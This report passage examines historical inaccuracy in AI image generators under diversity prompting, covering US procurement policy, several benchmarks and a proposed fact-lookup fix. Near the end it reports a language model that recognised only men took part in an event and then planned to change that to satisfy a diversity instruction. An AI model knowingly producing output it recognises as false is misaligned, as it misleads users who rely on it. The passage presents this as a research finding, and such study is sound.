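Congress has questioned Adobe about AI, but apparently not about these pictures. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* shows that its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to Adobe on 13 March 2025. Fifteen other companies got similar letters. Jordan wanted the companies' communications with the Biden administration about moderating and suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* adds that the inquiry covered efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget calls the requests subpoenas, but the committee's list labels other requests as subpoenas and not these.

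The inquiry raises another possible cause, that the government pushed companies to diversify their output, but Jordan's request is not evidence that it did. The committee's list includes no further letter to Adobe up to July 2026.

In an executive order of 23 July 2025, President Trump wrote that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). The order names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects its examples to Gemini and Meta's Imagine. Firefly also drew Black Founding Fathers and Vikings, but none of the reports about it mentions a pope.

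Trump's explanation was close to Thompson's. The order attributes the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google had admitted to tuning for variety, but Raghavan denied that it had wanted inaccurate pictures. The order therefore presents the inaccuracy as a deliberate trade-off, though Google had called it an oversight.

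Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful and prioritize "historical accuracy", among other things. It must also be politically neutral, and its developers may not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump's definition of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which describes diversity prompting fairly well. The order's leading example is about pictures, but it defines a language model as one that answers in natural language, so its purchasing rules don't apply to a stand-alone image generator such as Firefly.

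The White House budget office partly closed that gap on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request, which can include system prompts and the results of bias tests. An agency buying Firefly could therefore ask Adobe how it distributes race and skin tone across regions, information Adobe has not published. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

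The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, weakened the requirements further. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency's contract clause, effective from 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and a proposed ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts towards "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", a list that omits the order's word "historical". The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the meaning of that phrase unclear (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers products in which a language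 model is a material feature, so it too seems to leave out a generator that only makes pictures.

The Pentagon kept the order's wording. On 20 October 2026, its contracting-policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates for requesting and enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Tenaglia said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

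## What diversity prompting costs in historical accuracy and how it can be corrected

The press tests of early 2024 didn't measure error rates. Later that year, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure systematically how much historical accuracy a generator loses when someone adds a diversity instruction to the prompt. Their "factuality tax" is the loss of demographic factuality, meaning how closely the races and genders in a picture match those of the people who took part in the event. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people, and they didn't test Firefly, though a German group did in 2025.

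### Scoring a picture of a group

The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 records. Each names a historical event, a group of participants, and the races or genders of its members. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed events from 1700 to 2024, a period that includes the Founding Fathers and the German army of 1945 but not the Vikings. GPT-4o also wrote search queries about who took part, then labelled each group from the Wikipedia passages the searches returned. Two student volunteers checked 130 records and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

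For each record, a generator draws the faces of representative participants. A program called FairFace then assigns each face one of two genders and one of seven racial groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino.

Two measures matter most here. Accuracy on the groups involved is the share of the seven groups that the picture correctly shows or leaves out, based on which groups took part in the real event. Excess diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the real event, divided by seven.

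Suppose a picture of the Founding Fathers, who were all white, shows white, Black, East Asian and Latino men. Of the seven groups counted, it correctly includes one and correctly leaves out three, so its accuracy is (1 + 3)/7, or 57%. It shows four groups when there was only one, so its excess diversity is (4 − 1)/7, or 43%.

If every man in the picture were Black, it would beat the mixed picture on both measures. It would be wrong about two groups and right about five, for an accuracy of 71%, and would have no excess diversity. Wan and colleagues also score the most common group in each picture, which catches this case, so a mostly white picture gets 100% and the all-Black one 71%. Another weakness is that the measures count groups, not people. If FairFace mistakes one white face in a crowd of fifty for a Latino one, accuracy drops from 100% to 86%.

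The Founding Fathers are also an unusually easy case, because they were all of one race. In DoFaiR's data, the average race record involves 2.3 groups. An accurate picture of a mixed group, such as American soldiers in the Second World War, is harder to define. It might show any four people who could have served together, or it might need to reflect the army's racial proportions. DoFaiR instead marks a picture down for omitting any group that took part, even if the picture has room for only a few faces.

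*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a user study, argues that the idea of a "factuality tax" is too restrictive. Some participants preferred the more diverse pictures because they found them truer. One said of a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus, "I think that's just how it is." Many others worried about accuracy. The argument is convincing for a crowd of worshippers with no stated place or date, but not for the constitutional convention, because historians know who the delegates were.

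### What the instructions did to DALL-E 3

Wan and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 with and without two diversity instructions from earlier research. For race, one instruction was to show people "from diverse racial groups", and the other was that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races".

DALL-E 3's accuracy on the racial groups involved was 64.9% without an instruction and about 56.5% with either instruction. This means the average picture went from about two and a half wrong groups out of seven to about three. Deciding by coin toss whether to include each group would give an accuracy of 50%. Excess diversity rose from 19% to 28% with the first instruction and 31% with the second. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other.

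With the diversity instructions, DALL-E 3's pictures became more diverse for only 54.7% of the race records, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases. So about 35% of all the race records became both more diverse and less accurate. Where diversity rose without a loss of accuracy, the actual historical group may have been racially mixed.

The paper's headline figures are less reliable. The paper reports that the instructions increased the divergence from real diversity by 182% on average and cut accuracy by 11%. In the gender results, one DALL-E 3 row matches a Stable Diffusion row to two decimal places on all four measures, which is almost certainly a copying error. The 182% figure averages four DALL-E 3 comparisons, one of which uses the duplicated row. The two race comparisons average 57%. The gender increases are around 300%, largely because DALL-E 3's excess gender diversity was only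 5% to begin with.

DALL-E 3's accuracy was already poor, at 64.9%, before anyone added an instruction. Its own prompt rewriting could be part of the cause. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's default settings, so software tuned to describe varied people had probably already rewritten the plain prompts. But Stable Diffusion 2, which they ran themselves without such a step, did slightly worse at 63.7%, so rewriting is unlikely to be the main cause. The generators may lack information about who took part in less famous events, and FairFace's mistakes would lower the scores further.

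Other research finds that image generators get the past wrong even when nobody asks for diversity. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) analyses HistVis, a dataset of 30,000 pictures by three open models of people doing everyday things in ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries. The pictures include headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. One of the models, Stable Diffusion XL, made 93% of its pictures of the 17th century in the style of engravings.

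De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also found that the people's races and genders often didn't fit the period. This is weaker evidence than the laptop, because they compared the pictures with a language model's estimate of who was plausible rather than with historical records. Their prompts also named no country, so "a person listening to music in the 18th century" could be almost anyone.

### Firefly's own result

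In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested Firefly and eight other generators. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 short prompts, and each generator produced 100 images per prompt. Twenty of the prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and gender open, while the other forty, such as "pope" and "Roman legionary", imply a gender or a race.

DivBench measures two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall is the share of the groups belonging there that the generator shows. A generator that draws both men and women as popes has a gender precision of one half, because only men have been eligible. One that draws only men as CEOs has perfect precision but a recall of one half, because it leaves out women.

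Firefly had the highest recall of the nine generators but lacked the high precision that the others generally had. The others, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, rarely added people who didn't belong but left out many who did. Firefly also had the best combined score, because that score weights the two errors equally. A generator can therefore come first on a diversity benchmark and still make the kind of mistake that Albergotti reported.

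This supports the claim that the fault outlasted Semafor's article better than the forum complaints do, because the prompts were fixed in advance and each produced 100 pictures. However, Friedrich and colleagues don't name the version of Firefly, and they present the scores only as charts. Some of their labels are also debatable. For example, they treat "alchemist" and "aristocrat" as open to people of any race, but "Olympic medal winner" as implying a particular race. The result doesn't identify the mechanism, but it shows a lot of variety with little regard for context, as one would expect if Firefly's software varied people without checking the setting.

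### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues proposed a correction that keeps the diversity instruction but adds historical facts to the prompt:

1. A language model receives the event and the group that the user wants to see.
2. It either recalls who took part or reads Wikipedia passages that a search has found.
3. It writes a short account of the races or genders involved.
4. Software adds that account to the prompt, beside the diversity instruction.
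5. DALL-E 3 draws the picture from the longer prompt.

They compared this with telling the language model to "think step by step" before writing the prompt. The table gives DALL-E 3's results for race, with a range where the two diversity instructions gave different scores.

| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy on groups involved | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 28.4–31.0% |
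| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 21.1–23.5% |
| Instruction and recalled facts | 60.9–66.1% | 22.0–26.3% |
| Instruction and Wikipedia facts | 68.6–69.5% | 14.4–15.0% |

With facts from Wikipedia, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than without any diversity instruction. Facts that the language model recalled from its training were less reliable, and with one of the two diversity instructions, accuracy was lower than with no instruction. Even in the best result, about two groups in seven were wrong.

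The Wikipedia result probably overstates how well the correction works. Wan and colleagues found the passages with the same search method they had used to label the benchmark, so the correction could draw on much the same material that defined the right answers. A fairer test would take its labels from another source, such as historians' own figures.

Friedrich and colleagues tried a similar method on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt, such as a pope, several times, and added the most common answer to the prompt. With these prompts, Stable Diffusion scored higher than Firefly on precision and recall. When they instead varied gender and race at random, precision fell. On these prompts, then, variety didn't have to reduce accuracy. But the prompts mostly described familiar types of people, and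 a language model is more likely to be right about the gender of popes than about who took part in an obscure 18th-century revolt.

Both studies largely support Albergotti's prediction in Semafor that the problem would ease as models got better at understanding language. In each, the improvement came from using a language model to infer what the prompt implied. Wan and colleagues could not test their method on Stable Diffusion 2 because it failed to produce meaningful pictures from the method's long prompts.

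The step-by-step test complicates the prediction. In some cases the language model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then generated a plan to change that because the instruction asked for diversity. Better understanding doesn't settle whether the fact or the instruction should take priority when they conflict, so the company has to decide that and build it into the software.

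### Newer generators

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of prompts for groups whose members should all share a race or gender, such as "The founding fathers". DALL-E 3 drew the expected people 92% of the time and the new generator 97%. The new generator also drew a wider range of people when prompts left race open. When asked for one person, it drew a white person 67% of the time, compared with 90% for DALL-E 3. It improved on both measures, which suggests that the trade-off in DoFaiR isn't inevitable, although OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the historical test contained.

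DALL-E 3's 92% in OpenAI's test is compatible with its 65% on DoFaiR because OpenAI tested only uniform groups, while DoFaiR includes many mixed ones. A generator that draws white people nine times in ten will also usually get the Founding Fathers right by default. OpenAI's finding that DALL-E 3 drew men 86% of the time when asked for one person is harder to reconcile with Hammad and Sowah's finding that it usually drew more women than men. The prompts differed, but the gap is so large that no single measurement of a generator's defaults should be given much weight.

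OpenAI wrote that it eventually wanted to match the people in such pictures to each user's location, as Adobe was already doing. It also said that the generator should follow a user's instructions about someone's race, even if the result is historically inaccurate.

A later audit, Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), found very little variety among the people in 3,200 pictures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 made from four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". Face-analysis software classed 96.4% of the people as white (95.9% for Google and 96.9% for OpenAI). It classed no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black. The software may have counted too many people as white, since Balestri's separate skin-tone measurements put a fair number of the people in Google's pictures in the medium range, though make-up explains some of those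 measurements.

The audit used no historical prompts and did not test Firefly, so it can't show whether either company fixed its historical images. Its results do show why accurate images of the Founding Fathers would be poor evidence of a fix. A generator that draws almost everyone as white would get their race right without using any information about 1787, but it would get the participants' race wrong in events where few of them were white.

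*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) also found too little variety when it compared newer generators with US census figures. Even for the two generators that came closest, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, about 31% of the people in the images would have to change racial category to match the census. Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%.

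According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, the generator's "thinking mode" can search the web and reason about a prompt before producing an image. This is close to the correction that Wan and colleagues proposed, and it could in principle establish who fought for Germany in 1945. But neither this card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports any test of historical accuracy or of how varied the people in the images are. Both concentrate on harmful content, such as sexual or violent images, and on misuse in areas such as biology.
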